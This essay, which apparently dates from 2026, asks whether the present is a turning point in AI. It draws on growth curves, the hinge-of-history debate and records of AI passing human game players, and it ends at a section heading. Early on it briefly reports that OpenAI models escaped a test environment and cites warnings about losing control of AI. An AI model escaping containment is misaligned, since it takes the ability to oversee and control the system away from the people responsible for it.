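# Is the present a turning point? Records of AI progress toward fixed standards, and how they are extrapolated

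## What the question is and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do work that otherwise takes human thought. Since the 1950s, researchers have measured their progress by testing these machines with tasks such as playing a strong opponent at a game, solving mathematics problems or writing a program. Machines have passed many of these tests, and people have often taken the latest pass as a sign that they live at a turning point. Whether the test records support that view depends on what "turning point" means and what the records measure.

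Two events of late 2026 show why people are asking this question now. An OpenAI security model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, had released a proof, found with the company's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers. Two groups that work on Lean, a language in which computers check proofs step by step, certified the proof a day later. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no human yet fully understands it.

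Some prominent people had reached a conclusion before then. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said "This is the moment" in a July interview reported in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The singularity is the supposed threshold at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and the future becomes very hard to foresee. Brian Jackson, an analyst in the same article, disagreed, saying that the OpenAI models that had just escaped a test environment were still pursuing a task that humans had set them. In September the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio described recent cybersecurity incidents as a preview of losing control of AI, in *AI Is at a Turning Point* (Bengio, 2026). Marshall (2026) wrote in *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty* that key decisions across society could soon pass from humans to machines.

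### Speed, break and influence

People mean different things by "we live at a turning point". It can be a claim about speed, that progress is faster now than ever before. It can be a claim about a break, that progress has left the path its earlier record suggested. Or it can be a claim about influence, that this period will shape the future more than any other, which philosophers discuss under the name "hinge of history". People easily move from one of these claims to another, but evidence for one does not by itself support the others.

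A quantity can grow at great speed without a break from its trend. In April 1977 President Carter told Americans that people had used more oil in the 1950s than in all of earlier history, and had done so again in the 1960s. In *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis* (1978), the physicist Bartlett pointed out that growth of 7 percent a year is enough to produce this pattern. At that rate consumption doubles every ten years, and each decade's use exceeds everything before it. Carter's remark was therefore good evidence that oil use had never been so high, but no evidence that it had departed from its trend.

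To find a break, we need a trend and a way to measure distance from it. *Discontinuous progress investigation*, by the research group AI Impacts, measures that distance in years and defines a discontinuity as progress that arrives far earlier than extrapolation predicts. For example, a ship launched in 1900 at the size the trend would have reached in 2000 is a discontinuity of a hundred years. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) applied this measure to 37 technological trends and found ten events that clearly put a trend more than a century ahead of where extrapolation placed it.

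Several of the ten had very little effect on the future. The steamship *Great Eastern* seems to have weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it roughly 400 years ahead of trend. It never filled its holds, ran at a loss for years and ended up laying telegraph cable, and on many measures some forty years passed before anyone built a larger ship. The Paris Gun of the First World War fired shells to an altitude of 25 miles when the previous record was about one mile, but it was a poor weapon. The Pyramid of Djoser was the first of five record pyramids that raised the height of the world's tallest structure from 13 metres to 146.5 in about a century, after which nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. Nuclear weapons are also on the list. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half the strength of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its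 strength, and in 1945 they reached around 4,500 times its strength. That jump did change what states could do to one another, but we know this from what the bombs do to cities, since an unlabelled chart of explosive strength would look much like one of gun altitude.

Another difficulty with breaks is that their size depends on the curve one fits. Grace calculated that the *Great Eastern* was 400 years early by extending a straight line or an exponential through the sizes of British warships. A steeper curve, which goes to infinity in the late 1860s, fits those sizes better, and against it the ship is 11 or 13 years early.

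Influence can also come without a record or a break. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, a blog essay by Scott Alexander, suggests that humanity probably came closest to destroying itself in 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had to judge whether a warning of American missiles was real. If so, that night was one of the most consequential in history, though the weapons involved were already decades old.

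Fair Observer's *Singularity and the Doomsday Clock* is a full example of the slide from fast progress to a decisive moment. It asks whether the most decisive moment in human history is now under way, answers that it seems so, and offers as support the fable of the chessboard, in which someone puts one grain of wheat on the first square, two on the second, four on the third and so on. (The total is about 18 quintillion grains, not the 18 trillion given in the article.) If AI does double repeatedly in some respect, that shows only that progress is fast. One might well argue that fast progress makes decisive events more likely, and Alexander argues something similar, but that step needs premises about what the progress makes possible, which the fable doesn't provide.

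### A quantity that doubles every year

The chessboard example shows why the speed claim is often true but rarely informative. A quantity grows exponentially if it grows by the same percentage in every period. Its doubling time, the time it takes to double, is roughly 70 divided by that percentage, so an economy growing at 3 percent a year doubles in about 23 years. Computers have improved much faster. *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post by the computer scientist Ed Felten on the blog of CITP, a Princeton research centre, puts their doubling time at 18 months over roughly fifty years.

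Something that starts at size 1 and doubles every year has size 2ⁿ after *n* years. It gained 2ⁿ⁻¹ in the latest year and 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 in all the earlier years together.

| Year | Size at the end | Gain in that year | Gain in all earlier years together | Rise on a logarithmic scale (doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 16 | 15 | 1 |
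| 10 | 1,024 | 512 | 511 | 1 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 524,288 | 524,287 | 1 |

So an observer in year 20 can truthfully say that more happened that year than in all of previous history, and an observer in year 3 could say the same. If growth is slower, the statement is still true, but of a longer period. Whatever the doubling time is, the most recent doubling period adds about as much as everything before it.

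The last column uses a logarithmic scale, on which multiplying by a given number always covers the same distance, so going from 1 to 2 takes up as much room as going from 1,000 to 2,000. Steady exponential growth appears on this scale as a straight line, with no year that stands out. At any point in such growth, an observer therefore has grounds for the speed claim but not for the break claim. Altman seems to accept this about AI. In a 2025 essay quoted in Maginative's *Sam Altman says the Singularity is Here, and it's Disappointingly Boring*, he wrote that technological progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, "but it's one smooth curve".

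The choice of scale can change the answer a lot, even with real data. Alexander looked at world output over the lifetime of another writer, Freddie deBoer, during which it rose from about $40 trillion a year to about $120 trillion. That increase is two thirds of all growth in history on an ordinary scale, but only about 20 percent by Alexander's estimate on a logarithmic scale. The logarithmic figure depends on where one starts counting, since a tripling is a fifth of the total only if output has tripled five times in all. The starting point matters much less on an ordinary scale.

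Kevin Kelly drew the general lesson in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published in The Technium in 2006. He was criticizing a chart by the inventor Ray Kurzweil that shows the major events of cosmic and human history as a line running down to a singularity. Kelly observed that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and found the singularity due in 1800. Part of the problem is the horizontal axis, which counts years back from the present on a logarithmic scale. The period from 1 to 10 years ago gets as much width as the period from 1,000 to 10,000 years ago, so the line reaches "now" whenever the chart is drawn. This axis makes the present look special by construction, whereas a logarithmic scale for the quantity being measured removes that effect.

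Kurzweil (2006) replied in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* that he meant something like the horizon around a black hole, past which it is difficult to see, and had never meant a point of infinite growth. I think this reply is fair as far as it goes, since reaching a certain height on the curve can matter whatever the curve's shape.

Smooth progress on one measure can produce a jump on another, as it did with aeroplanes. They gained speed and range year by year from 1903, but could not set a record for crossing the Atlantic until their range reached some 1,600 miles. Alcock and Brown made the crossing in 1919 at an average of about four times the speed of the fastest liners, and Grace counts the flight among the ten large breaks.

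Growth need not be steadily exponential, either. In a comment on Felten's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that almost every measure of human output has grown faster than exponentially over the long run. He wrote that population once grew at 0.001 percent a year, then at 0.01, then 0.1, then 1, so its doubling time fell from about 70,000 years to about 70. On a logarithmic scale, such a record curves upward, and its latest stretch does stand out.

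Modis argues in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that every exponential in nature eventually turns out to be the early part of an S-curve, which levels off at a ceiling. On the standard S-curve, the yearly gain is largest halfway to the ceiling, when the percentage growth rate has already fallen to half its starting value. An ordinary chart would show that year's gain as the biggest on record, while a logarithmic chart would already show growth slowing.

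### Fixed standards, and two ways to count the time

All this assumes a measurable quantity, and "AI progress" is not one. Researchers can instead set a fixed standard, which is a level of performance that stays the same, and track how systems approach it. Examples are beating the world chess champion and getting the error rate on a given set of images below 5 percent.

Many fixed standards come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. FrontierMath, for example, is a collection of hard mathematics problems, and ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small games that come without instructions. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the top that it no longer distinguishes between them.

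Skill in games is usually measured by Elo, a rating scale on which the difference in points between two players gives their expected score. A lead of 100 points usually means an expected score of about 64 percent, and a lead of 400 about 91 percent. Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of anonymous AI models, rates the models in the same way. In the last full week of November 2026, its top two models, both from Google, were rated 1527 and 1520, according to ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). That seven-point lead means an expected score of 51 percent and is well within the margin of error. ITHome warns that the ratings reflect what users like and do not test ability. Arena's voters and the rival models also keep changing, so a rating of 1500 there is not a fixed standard in the way that beating a particular champion is.

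"How long does it take to reach a standard?" can be answered in calendar time or in resources. *Calendar time to a standard* is the number of years between the first attempt at a task, or the launch of a test, and the first system that succeeds. *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (Grace 2015) reports that chess programs took about four decades to get from beating beginners to surpassing Garry Kasparov, while backgammon programs took about two to make the equivalent climb. *Resources to a standard* are the training time, computing or money that a system built in a given year needs to reach it. Chess programs gained only 30 to 60 Elo points from each doubling of hardware (Grace 2015), so an improvement of 300 points by hardware alone took five to ten doublings, or 32 to 1,024 times as much hardware.

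Training time measures a resource, though people confuse it with calendar time because it is given in hours or days. If a training run that took eight hours last year takes one hour this year on the same machines, the resources needed have fallen by a factor of eight, but we cannot infer from this alone how many years the next hard task will remain unsolved.

A made-up case shows how the two measures relate. Suppose that with the methods of 2020 some result costs 1,024 units of computing, and that better methods halve the cost every year. (Improvement of this kind, which comes from methods and not from chips, is algorithmic progress.) A laboratory that can afford one unit a year gets the result in 2030, ten halvings later. If the laboratory also doubles its computing every year, the gap closes from both sides and it gets there in 2025. In general:

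years to the standard = log₂(cost ÷ budget) ÷ (halvings of cost per year + doublings of budget per year)

The resources needed fall at the same rate in both versions, but reaching the result takes ten years in one and five in the other. A harder result that needed about a million units in 2020 would take the one-unit laboratory twenty years. Calendar times can therefore lengthen from one standard to the next even while the resources needed for each keep halving at the same rate.

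Benchmark lifetimes can also shorten because a benchmark is released later, even if progress is no faster. Suppose someone turns the original 1,024-unit result into a benchmark in 2028. The one-unit laboratory still passes in 2030, so the benchmark lasts two years. If it had come out in 2020, it would have lasted ten. How long the Riemann hypothesis stood also depends on the starting date. It stood for 167 years counting from Riemann, and for three counting from the first public release of Claude.

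## Whether one's own time is likely to be special, and how people judge it

The best-known version of the claim about influence comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who wrote in 1984 that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history, and in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history". In a 2015 talk at the Oxford Union, he suggested that this may be the most critical part of the history of the universe, since humans may be the only intelligent beings in it and could still wipe themselves out before they spread beyond the Earth. *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2020) collects these remarks and points out that Parfit hardly argued for them. The one reason Parfit gave in the talk was that a large asteroid could end a civilisation that lives on a single planet, so the danger should fall once people live on several.

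MacAskill describes two views of history under which Parfit could be right. In the first, the "Time of Perils" (a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan), people have acquired the means to destroy themselves but not yet the wisdom to handle them, and the danger passes if they survive the next few centuries. The second is "value lock-in", which MacAskill associates with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on AI risk. In this view, some technology, most likely AI that surpasses humans, will let whoever controls it fix their values in place permanently. Both views are about how the present differs from the future as well as the past. If the risk of extinction were high now and stayed high forever, there would probably be no long future to protect, and reducing the risk this century would gain much less.

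### MacAskill's two arguments

MacAskill measures how influential a time is by how much good a unit of resources spent directly at that time would do, averaged over the possible outcomes. He chose this measure because it bears on whether donors who care about the far future should spend now or invest and spend later. Money invested at 5 percent a year grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so these donors always have a reason to wait. They should spend now only if present opportunities are so good that spending the much larger sum later would do less good.

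This is quite different from the everyday idea of a turning point. Someone who knew in 1910 what Hitler would become, and could have talked him out of politics, counts as highly influential even if they did nothing. A hunter-gatherer whose choice settled the future of the species does not count, because nobody at the time could have known it would. The first farmers could likewise score low even if they changed history more than anyone since.

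MacAskill tests the claim that people alive now are among the most influential who will ever live, say the top million out of an astronomical number. He sets the prior (the probability one gives a claim before looking at the evidence for it) by the rule that each person should reason as if they had been picked at random from the whole population. The chance of being among the *m* people who most have some property, in a population of *n*, is then *m*/*n*. For example, a random Scot has 100 chances in 5.4 million of being among the hundred funniest people in Scotland. If humanity settles even a thousandth of the stars in the galaxy, a trillion trillion people may be still to come, and the chance of being in the top million is one in a million trillion, about the same as being dealt a royal flush three times in a row. With only a hundred trillion people to come, the chance is still one in a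 hundred million.

Evidence can quickly overcome a low prior. Any particular order of a shuffled pack has a prior of about 1 in 10⁶⁸, yet a person who sees the cards laid out is right to believe they are in that order. MacAskill answers that the hinge claim is more like finding the cards in perfect order, from the two of clubs upwards, which should make a person suspect that nobody shuffled the pack. Similarly, someone who concludes that they are among the most influential people of all time should suspect a mistake in their reasoning, because that conclusion is much more often mistaken than true.

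MacAskill also calculates that raising the probability of a claim from one in a hundred million to one in ten takes evidence about 10 million times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. This ratio is called a Bayes factor. A randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance gives a Bayes factor of about 3, and statisticians call 100 decisive. The arguments for the Time of Perils and for value lock-in are informal, and MacAskill can't see how they could be millions of times stronger than the evidence from such a trial.

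MacAskill's other argument is inductive. He would rather a well-educated European of 1600 had passed money on to us than tried to do good with it. That person believed witches could summon storms and mice arose spontaneously in piles of straw, could do nothing about asteroids, and regarded slavery as natural. Even people in 1970 had not heard of nuclear winter. Influence in his sense has risen with knowledge, and knowledge should keep growing, so he expects later people to be more influential than we are.

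### Mogensen's reply

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, rejects both arguments but does not claim that we live at the hinge. The argument from the prior has three premises: an astronomical number of people will live, each of us should reason as a random pick from among them, and the evidence is too weak to overcome the resulting odds. Mogensen rejects the first premise. He uses the second in his own reasoning and does not dispute the third.

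For Parfit, the hinge is a time when humanity's survival is in doubt. Under MacAskill's wording, an astronomical number of people will live, which means humanity will survive for a very long time. Someone who knew they lived at his hinge would have no reason to worry about extinction this century. Mogensen therefore suggests requiring only that the *expected* number of people (the average over possible futures, weighted by their probability) be astronomical. A person can accept that and still think that humanity may soon die out.

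With this change the tiny prior disappears. Let *N* be the number of people alive now or still to come, in millions. For any given *N*, the chance of being in the top million is 1/*N*. When *N* is uncertain, the overall chance is the average of 1/*N*, written E(1/*N*), and one cannot get it by averaging *N* first and then taking 1/E(*N*). Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the 7.7 billion people of Mogensen's example are the last, and a 90 percent chance of a trillion trillion more:

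1/E(*N*) ≈ 1/(0.9 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 10⁻¹⁸

E(1/*N*) ≈ 0.1 × 1/7,700 ≈ 0.000013, or 1 in 77,000

The correct prior is thirteen orders of magnitude higher than the one MacAskill used. It is still low, and raising it to one in ten would take a Bayes factor of about 8,600. But nearly all of that probability comes from the possibility that today's people are the last, in which case being in the top million only means standing out among one's contemporaries. If the claim is about everyone now alive, which is closer to Parfit's talk of a "period", the prior is at least 10 percent, because if today's people are the last, there are no later generations to compare them with. Most of the improbability in MacAskill's argument therefore comes from assuming a long future and counting individuals.

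One might try to defend the argument by including people who have already died. At least 100 billion people have lived, so the chance of being among the million most influential so far is at most 1 in 100,000. Mogensen replies that a donor can't send money to the past, so this comparison doesn't matter for the donor's decision. Besides, MacAskill himself believes the present is more influential than any earlier time.

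That belief is also a problem for the inductive argument, which assumes that influence has been rising and that knowledge will keep growing. Mogensen doesn't dispute the growth of knowledge, but he doubts the rise in influence because nearly all of MacAskill's evidence compares us with earlier people. Little of it shows whether, for example, people in 1600 were more influential than people in 1300. The sampling rule also gives a low prior to the claim that we are more influential than everyone before us, so anyone who relies on MacAskill's first argument should be wary of the second.

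Mogensen also finds the definition unclear in places. MacAskill says that the probabilities are our own, but judged by what we believe today, a person in 1600 could have done a great deal of good and not known how. We can fix this by asking how much good that person would have done if they had tried, using their beliefs to determine what they would have chosen and ours to evaluate the result. The distinction between spending and investing is harder to fix. MacAskill counts time spent recruiting altruists as investment, but he seems to count founding a religion that shapes values for centuries as spending. If investment means any use of resources for the sake of the distant future, then everything these donors do is investment, and there is no longer a choice between spending and investing.

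I think the most damaging objection is to the last step, from rising influence to the conclusion that we should save. In a made-up example, a unit of resources spent directly does 1 unit of good in 1600, 10 in 1900 and 100 today, and investing it does exactly as much good at each date. Influence in MacAskill's sense has risen a hundredfold, yet waiting never had any advantage. A donor needs to know the gap between spending and investing at each date, which MacAskill doesn't estimate. His point about ignorance is still a reason to think that later people will use money better, but it doesn't show that they will use it enough better to justify waiting.

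### Years, people and inventions

A similar but simpler argument has circulated outside philosophy departments. In *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, the essayist deBoer criticizes the historian Yuval Noah Harari and others who expect AI to transform the world soon. The Copernican principle in cosmology is the assumption that humans do not observe the universe from a privileged place. DeBoer wants commentators to assume by default that they don't live at a privileged time either. He assumes that humanity will last 300,000 years, of which 50,000 are still to come, and that a long life is 100 years. He concludes that a lifetime is ".33%" of the whole and so is unlikely to contain the most important part. He allows that a time could be special, but calls that an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence.

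Scott Alexander, whom deBoer had named as an offender, replied in Astral Codex Ten. He noted that 100 years in 300,000 is 0.033 percent, a tenth of deBoer's figure, a correction that strengthens deBoer's case. His main objection was that deBoer should not be counting years. The 0.033 percent is right for events such as asteroid strikes, which are equally likely in any year, but other events are equally likely per person. The chance that the greatest playwright in history is alive now depends on the share of all people who are alive now, which deBoer himself puts at about 7 percent of everyone born so far, roughly 200 times the share by years. Inventions, new weapons and environmental damage depend on how much technology is advancing, and Alexander thinks an even larger share of that advance falls within living memory.

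DeBoer had tried to preempt this by arguing that progress slowed about fifty years ago, and that electrification, sanitation, germ theory and the other advances of roughly 1830 to 1970 mattered far more than the iPhone. Alexander answered with total factor productivity, the part of economic output that extra labour and capital don't explain. He estimated roughly from one paper's chart that about 35 percent of the growth in this productivity has come in deBoer's lifetime on a linear scale, and about 15 percent on a logarithmic one.

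DeBoer's remark also undercuts his own principle. The years from 1830 to 1970 make up about 0.05 percent of his 300,000 years. If they were so much more consequential than the rest, then anyone who followed the temporal Copernican principle during that period would have been wrong about their own time. A reader commenting under deBoer's essay made the point that even if the chance of losing an aircraft on a given flight is one in ten million, that is no comfort to a passenger who has just seen a wing come off.

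Alexander arrives at a prior of about 15 percent that the most exciting technical advance so far falls in a given modern lifetime. He doubles this to about 30 percent for a "singularity", which he takes from the economist Robin Hanson to mean a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, because such a change has happened twice. Doubling is close enough, since two independent chances of 15 percent give 28 percent. But I'd treat the result with caution, because it is the chance that one of two *past* revolutions would fall in a stretch of progress as long as a modern lifetime. It applies to the years ahead only if they bring as much progress as the last few decades did.

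Alexander is less sure about the end of the world. If it came tomorrow, 7 percent of all the people who ever lived would be alive to see it, so nobody in the last generation should be amazed to find themselves there. But he says he doesn't know how to get from how surprising it would be to live at the end of the world to how likely the world is to end. His reply to deBoer doesn't need that step, because he thinks observation should quickly outweigh any of these priors. For example, the prior chance of being born in Los Angeles is 0.05 percent, but seeing the Hollywood sign out of the window is enough to overcome it.

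### How heavy the burden of proof is

In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky, who then co-led the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, addressed the same issue as someone who holds the belief being criticised. He gave a 15 to 30 percent chance that this century is the most important one, a range he reached by multiplying the chances of successive steps. He gave about a two-thirds chance that AI able to automate scientific research would arrive by 2100, at least a one-half chance that humans would then cease to be the main force in world events, and at least a one-half chance that whatever replaced them would build a stable civilisation across the galaxy. Multiplying the first two chances gives about one in three, and multiplying all three gives about one in six.

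He takes seriously the feeling that this is "too wild", and turns it into a prior. Humans have existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries, depending on whom one counts as human. If the future is as long as the past, a given century has between 1 chance in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 of being the most important, and if civilisation lasts for billions of years it has less than 1 in 10 million. Karnofsky then argues that these figures are too low. Anyone who expects billions of years ahead must also think that we live very near the beginning, when the important decisions might well fall. If there is a 10 percent chance that people launch a galaxy-wide civilisation in the next 100 centuries, then each of those centuries has about 1 chance in 1,000 of being the one that matters most for the launch. By his reckoning this leaves a gap of about 100-fold for the evidence about AI to fill. (Dividing 15 to 30 percent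 by 1 in 1,000 gives 150 to 300.)

MacAskill comes surprisingly close to this figure. He thinks the strongest argument that we live at the most influential time is that the world economy can't go on growing as it does. Growth of 2 percent a year for 10,000 years would produce 10¹⁹ times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. The fast-growing era must therefore be short, and if there is even a 10 percent chance that the most influential time falls in such an era, we should give at least a 10 percent chance to its falling in the same 10,000 years as us. Spread evenly over 100 centuries, that is again 1 in 1,000 for each. MacAskill points out that the argument does not favour our century over the next few, which is the comparison that matters to a donor who can wait.

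The table compares these ways of counting. For the last two rows, I divided the 8 billion people alive now by the population totals that MacAskill considers.

| What one counts | What stands for "now" | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth so far, on a logarithmic scale (Astral Codex Ten) | deBoer's lifetime | 1 in 7 |
| People born so far (deBoer) | everyone alive | 1 in 14 |
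| Years in a span of 300,000 (deBoer, corrected) | a life of 100 years | 1 in 3,000 |
| Centuries, with a future as long as the past (Karnofsky) | this century | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| Centuries, if civilisation lasts billions of years (Karnofsky) | this century | less than 1 in 10 million |
| People to come, if there are 100 trillion (MacAskill) | everyone alive | 1 in 12,500 |
| People to come, if there are a trillion trillion (MacAskill) | everyone alive | 1 in 125 trillion |

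Philosophers use the term "reference class" for the group from which one imagines oneself drawn, and the table shows how much the results depend on the choice of group. The largest differences come from whether the count includes a long future. If it leaves the future out, the present makes up a good part of history, but a long enough future can make any share as small as one likes. Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, proposed a prior that gives earlier people better odds of being the most influential. MacAskill objected that its result also depends heavily on the reference class, and that under this prior we should have expected the most influential people to be in the past. His objection is reasonable, but his own prior is no less sensitive to the size of the future he assumes.

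It seems better to choose the count that fits whatever produces the event, which for very capable AI is presumably the effort people put into building it. A report by Open Philanthropy, summarised by Karnofsky, forecasts the arrival of such AI almost entirely from the length and size of the effort so far. Its approach is modelled on an old puzzle about the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day until now. In the simplest version, due to Laplace, *n* years of failure leave a chance of *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1) of success within the next *m* years. Researchers had been trying since 1956, so by 2021 they had failed for about 65 years, and the chance of success by 2036 was 15/81, or 18.5 percent. After 10,000 years of failure, the chance of success within the next 15 years would have been about 0.15 percent. The report's fuller models gave a best guess of 8 percent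 by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100.

Karnofsky notes that starting the count at the dawn of civilisation lowers these numbers less than one might expect if one counts researchers' time or computing, because most of both is recent and the coming decades will add a large part of the total. This way of counting therefore makes the burden of proof modest, but only for claims about when such AI arrives. Concluding that the period is also the most influential in history still requires Karnofsky's other two steps, for which he gives rough judgements.

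### Can people tell when their own time matters?

In doubting the hinge claim, MacAskill assumes that people are poor judges of importance. In 1974 the media scholar Jib Fowles named one form of this weakness chronocentrism, the belief that one's own time is more important than all others. Fowles did not measure how common this belief is or how much it distorts people's judgment.

MacAskill cites Li Si, an adviser to the king of Qin, as an example of people overrating the importance of events around them. Li Si urged the king to conquer the other Chinese states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". He had an interest in making the moment sound unique, but he was also living through one of the more consequential episodes in Chinese history. By 221 BC Qin had conquered the other states, and its king became the first emperor of a unified China.

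A bias toward seeing one's own time as special makes that feeling weaker evidence of a turning point, but it is not evidence against one. If people in every age are equally inclined to call their own time special, their saying so is as likely in an ordinary age as in a special one. The Bayes factor is then 1, and we should keep whatever probability we had before. Lowering it would be a mistake, and deBoer comes close to making it when he adds human vanity to his count of years as a second reason for doubt.

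*The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) reports a similar-sounding effect in how people predict changes in themselves, based on six studies with more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. In the largest, 7,519 adults filled in a short personality test as they were now. Half then filled it in as they would have ten years earlier, and half as they expected to ten years later. The researchers compared each age group's predictions with the memories of people ten years older, so they compared the change 18-year-olds expected by 28 with the change 28-year-olds remembered since 18. At every age, people expected less change than their elders remembered. The same pattern appeared when 2,717 people rated their values and when 7,130 reported their favourite music, food, hobby and holiday and the name of their best friend.

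The last study measured the mistake in dollars. The researchers split 170 people into two groups. They asked one group how much they would pay today to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, and the average answer was $129. They asked the other group how much they would pay to see the band that had been their favourite ten years ago play next week, and the average was $80.

Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the studies relied on people's memories of their past selves, and that measurements of actual change would have been more convincing. Quoidbach and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They took a separate sample of 3,808 Americans who had taken a personality test twice, about ten years apart, and calculated how closely the two sets of answers agreed, on a scale where 1 means no change. Agreement was 0.52 for these Americans. In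 the French study, it was 0.51 between present and remembered personality, and 0.65 between present and predicted personality. On this comparison, people seem to remember roughly how much they have changed but underestimate how much they will change. The comparison is imperfect because the samples took different questionnaires, and because random error also lowers the agreement between two real sittings of a test, which makes actual change look larger than it was.

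Berreby reported a different objection from the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg. Someone with a 30 percent chance of changing each of five favourites should guess "the same" for each one, but should still expect one or two to change. The chance that at least one does is 83 percent. So a person can answer "the same" five times without being biased. The study's supplement gives this some support. Participants originally answered on a four-point scale from "certainly the same" to "certainly different". The standardised effect was 0.06 on that scale, and 0.19 after the researchers reduced the answers to same or different. Ellenberg's objection doesn't apply to a follow-up in which 1,163 people said how much they had changed, or would change, "as a person". In that study too, people expected less change than others remembered.

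More recent data also indicate that people underestimate how much personality changes. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change between the ages of 15 and 90, and compared the answers with long-running surveys of 166,971 people in four countries. The Americans thought personality changes less than nearly everything else on the list, including income and health. In the surveys, it changed about as much as many of those things, and often more. Wright and colleagues add that the misconception seems to be specific to personality traits, which is a reason not to conclude that people underestimate change in general.

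The "end of history" illusion doesn't extend easily to eras. In *Chronocentrism and the “End of History” Illusion*, the economist Bellemare (2013) welcomed the study by Quoidbach and colleagues as strong support for what he had written about chronocentrism, but nobody in the study judged a period of history. The finding is also awkward for this use because the participants thought they had changed a lot in the past but would change little from now on. Someone who made the same error about history would expect the future to look much like the present, and would therefore be *less* likely to believe that AI is about to change everything.

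The closest thing to a direct test is whether people can recognise historic events as they happen. The philosopher Arthur Danto argued in 1965 that they can't, even in principle. An "ideal chronicler" who knew everything about the world up to the present would still not know how historians will judge it, because that depends on what happens next. To see the full significance of the storming of the Bastille that day, the chronicler would have had to foresee the French Revolution and how it would change ideas of sovereignty.

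Risi, Sharma, the historian Matthew Connelly and two colleagues tested Danto's argument in *Predicting history* (2019), using 1,952,029 cables that American diplomats and officials sent between 1973 and 1979. Decades later, government historians chose 1,723 of these, or 0.09 percent, for the official record of American foreign policy. To estimate how important each cable had seemed at the time, the researchers combined 22 pieces of information attached to it, such as its secrecy level and whether the sender had marked it for the president or secretary of state.

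The researchers scored the predictions with F1, which combines the share of flagged cables that the historians chose with the share of chosen cables that the senders had flagged. A perfect score is 1. When the researchers mixed chosen and unchosen cables in equal numbers, the senders' judgement scored 0.86, though calling every cable historic would have scored 0.67. On the full set, where unchosen cables outnumber chosen ones by more than a thousand to one, the score fell to 0.05.

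The historians chose 168 cables from 1979. Risi and Sharma trained a machine-learning model on the cables from 1973 to 1978, including their text, to stand in for the ideal chronicler.

| 1979 cables | Flagged and later chosen | Flagged but not chosen | Chosen but missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance at the time | 17 | 753 | 151 |
| Machine-learning model | 27 | 173 | 141 |

Only one in 45 of the cables that looked important at the time made it into the record. In Scientific American's *Automating History's First Draft* (2019), Connelly spoke of "a kind of narcissism of the present". That is one way to read the 753 false alarms, but the senders also did much better than chance. A cable picked at random had about 1 chance in 1,900 of being chosen, so a flag raised the odds about 43-fold. In MacAskill's terms, this is a Bayes factor of about 43, far more than the 3 he allows a borderline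 clinical trial and far less than the 10 million he asks for. It would also fall short of the factor of more than 100 that Karnofsky needs.

That figure would be a poor guide to eras, but it gives a sense of scale. The senders did best on very large events. Of the ten cables with the highest scores for importance at the time, eight concerned major events such as the Iranian Revolution and the Vietnamese invasion of Cambodia. They could also be badly wrong. The model ranked a cable about the State Department's policy of not hiring gay people second from bottom of all the chosen cables, but historians now see it as part of an important change in civil rights.

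Some of the false alarms may not be errors. The researchers read the model's 173 false alarms and found that 83 dealt with the same subjects as cables the historians had chosen, and the historians had no need to print every cable about the same negotiation. Emily Erikson, a sociologist who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that the choice of documents came down to the judgement of a few historians. Also, a diplomat who marks a cable "secret" and "urgent" is asking for it to be read carefully today, not predicting whether it will appear in history books. Most importantly for the question of turning points, all the cables came from the same seven years. The study can show that people in the 1970s had trouble picking out which of their own affairs would matter, but not whether the 1970s mattered more than the 1870s, or whether anyone alive in either decade could have known.

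## How long AI took to pass human players in games

Games give firmer evidence of change over time than people's impressions of their own era, because the rules of chess and Go have stayed the same while programs have improved. The human range is the span of skill from a beginner to the best player. If recent programs crossed it in fewer years than early ones did, that would be some evidence that AI now reaches fixed standards faster.

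In 2020 AI Impacts published short case histories that date the period over which AI passed human players in four games. The table gives the dates and length of each period, and its last column gives other lengths that the same evidence allows.

| Game | Beginner level | Top level | Years between | Other possible values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 | 40 to 56 |
| English draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | 38 | 33 to 43 |
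| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 | up to 49 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | about 21 | 20 or more |

### How firm the dates are

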